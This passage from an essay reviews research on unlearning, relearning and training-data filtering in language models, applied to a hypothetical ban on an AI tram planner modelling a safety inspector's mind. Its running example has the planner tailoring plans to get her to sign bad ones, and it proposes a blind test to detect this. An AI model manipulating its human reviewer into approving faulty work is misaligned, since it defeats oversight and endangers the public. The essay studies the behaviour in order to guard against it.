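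*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" when a model loses a fact but keeps others that imply it. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-offs of going further, using facts about characters in the Harry Potter books. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it if it knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. The researchers searched each model for such routes to 100 target facts. They then removed either the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact they found, or the targets with a minimal set of supporting facts that would block every route.

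The table shows the results for one unlearning technique. The third column gives a score from 0 to 1 for how thoroughly the technique broke the routes. The last column shows how often the model's answers about nearby facts stayed the same.

| Model | Facts removed | Routes broken | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% |
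| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cheapest set | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and cheapest set | 0.58 | 84% |

Choosing the supporting facts carefully clearly helps, and the compromise works well for Qwen with a short list of targets. But Qwen's average score over five unlearning techniques, using the cheapest sets, fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. A ban on modelling minds would have far more than 200 targets, and most of what supports them isn't a simple fact like who someone's father is.

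These tests measure what a model can answer. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) instead targeted the pattern of internal activity associated with a particular person or thing. Afterwards, questions designed to draw out the forgotten subject from Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 20% of the time, down from 64%. The researchers say they weakened the representation and don't claim to have deleted it permanently, which seems right given the 20% success rate.

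### How easily unlearned knowledge returns

Further training is a harsher test. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned models on material about invented authors that they had just unlearned. Models that had unlearned it with several common methods recovered it rapidly. Those that had used the paper's own method recovered it more slowly, but still faster than a model retrained without the material learned it. The comparison with retraining is essential because any model can learn facts it is trained on.

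Recovery of unlearned knowledge is more revealing when the new training text doesn't contain the facts. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that had unlearned the contents of certain biomedical articles and regained some of that knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose text. The knowledge can't have come from the new text, so at least some of it must have stayed in the weights, where unlearning had only blocked access to it. Consistent with this, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning barely altered activity in the first two thirds of the model's layers and mostly affected the last third, where the model selects its output.

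Researchers disagree about which harmless text is most likely to restore unlearned knowledge when a model is trained on it. *BLUR* concluded that closeness of topic matters most. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text about the same people in a different format didn't restore the forgotten facts, while similarly worded questions about other people did. If *Rethinking Benign Relearning* is right, routine training on reports about the inspector's colleagues could revive what the planner had unlearned about her, since the tram operator's reports on inspectors presumably all follow one template.

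The return isn't always complete. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retrained models recovered much of what they had lost but stayed below their original level, especially when they had unlearned 30% to 50% of the material. But a slow return doesn't prove that the information is gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on a version without some of the rules. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the more steps the network needed to produce the deleted rules again. It relearned the simplest of these rules more slowly than an untrained network learned them, because it first had to undo the suppression.

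### Leaving it out of the training data

Developers can avoid much of this by keeping the material out of training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered texts about potentially dangerous biology from the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the subject for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of the subject during pretraining, which more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning compared with filtering alone.

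Filtering is the strongest method here because the model never acquires most of the information, but it depends on finding the texts to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies getting good labels at scale as the critical problem. It discusses methods that instead steer what a model learns about a subject into particular weights during training, so that developers can remove those weights later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their data.

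Developers who want to filter out dangerous biology can at least list its topics, but nearly every text people write contains evidence about how they think, even a complaint about a late tram. A filter strict enough to remove that evidence would leave little besides mathematics and computer code.

A narrower filter that removes only people's identities is practical. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names in the training text with placeholders, so that every "Alice" in a document might become PERSON184. They trained pairs of small models that differed only in this respect. The models trained on placeholders did little better than guessing when answering factual questions from memory, but usually did better than the models trained on the original names when given a relevant text to read. In the largest training run, replacing names raised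 accuracy on one reading test from 49.8% to 56.7%, and the score on a fact-checking test from 86.0 to 95.1. The filter missed 10% to 13% of names, and a description such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without a name.

Cohen and colleagues succeeded in building models that rely on the evidence they receive instead of on memory. This result both helps and hinders a ban on modelling minds. A tram planner built this way would start out knowing almost nothing about the inspector, but if someone attached her file to the task, it might use the file better than an ordinary model would. The filter removed stored information but not the ability to reason about a person, as a language model does when it infers what someone cares about from a few minutes of conversation.

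### Good enough for a tram planner

Yudkowsky answered his own objection by arguing that an exclusion usually has a practical purpose and only needs to be good enough for that purpose. Designers may not need an AI that predicts everything else as accurately as possible and the forbidden subject not at all. In the house example, a family worried about burglars may only need the predictor to be unable to tell whether the house is empty tonight. Giving it only monthly totals for electricity and water might achieve that, though its hourly forecasts would be worse.

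The inspector's job gives the operator something similar to measure. In the earlier example, half of the plans were good, and she signed 70% of those and 30% of the rest, or 90% of both once the planner could tailor them to her. Suppose that some knowledge of her survives the exclusion and moves both rates a fraction f of the way towards 90%. Then

P(good | signed) = (0.7 + 0.2f) / (1 + 0.8f)

If the operator requires a signed plan to be good with probability at least 0.65, f can be at most about 0.16. This means she can sign at most about 39% of the bad plans.

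To test this, engineers could plant known faults in designs for invented cities and have both the planner and a second planner, which has never had any information about inspectors, write them up. Inspectors would judge both sets without knowing which planner wrote which. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 39% from one of 30% would take about 400 verdicts on each set. The test would be a lot of work for inspectors, but it needs neither a definition of a mind nor a probe that can find one. It would also detect a substitute model that plays the basement's role, provided the planner uses it to get plans signed.

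The test would be no use against mind crime, because signature rates are no evidence of whether a simulated passenger suffers. For that purpose, "good enough" might mean almost never failing, and there would be no way to count the failures.

One successful test would not be enough in the inspector's case either. The engineers should repeat it with her comments and past verdicts attached, since removing stored facts can leave the planner able to use new ones. They should also train a copy of the planner on ordinary reports about other inspectors and measure how long the rate takes to pass 39%. If a normal month's reports are enough, the operator will have to repeat the removal every month or keep those reports out of the planner's training.
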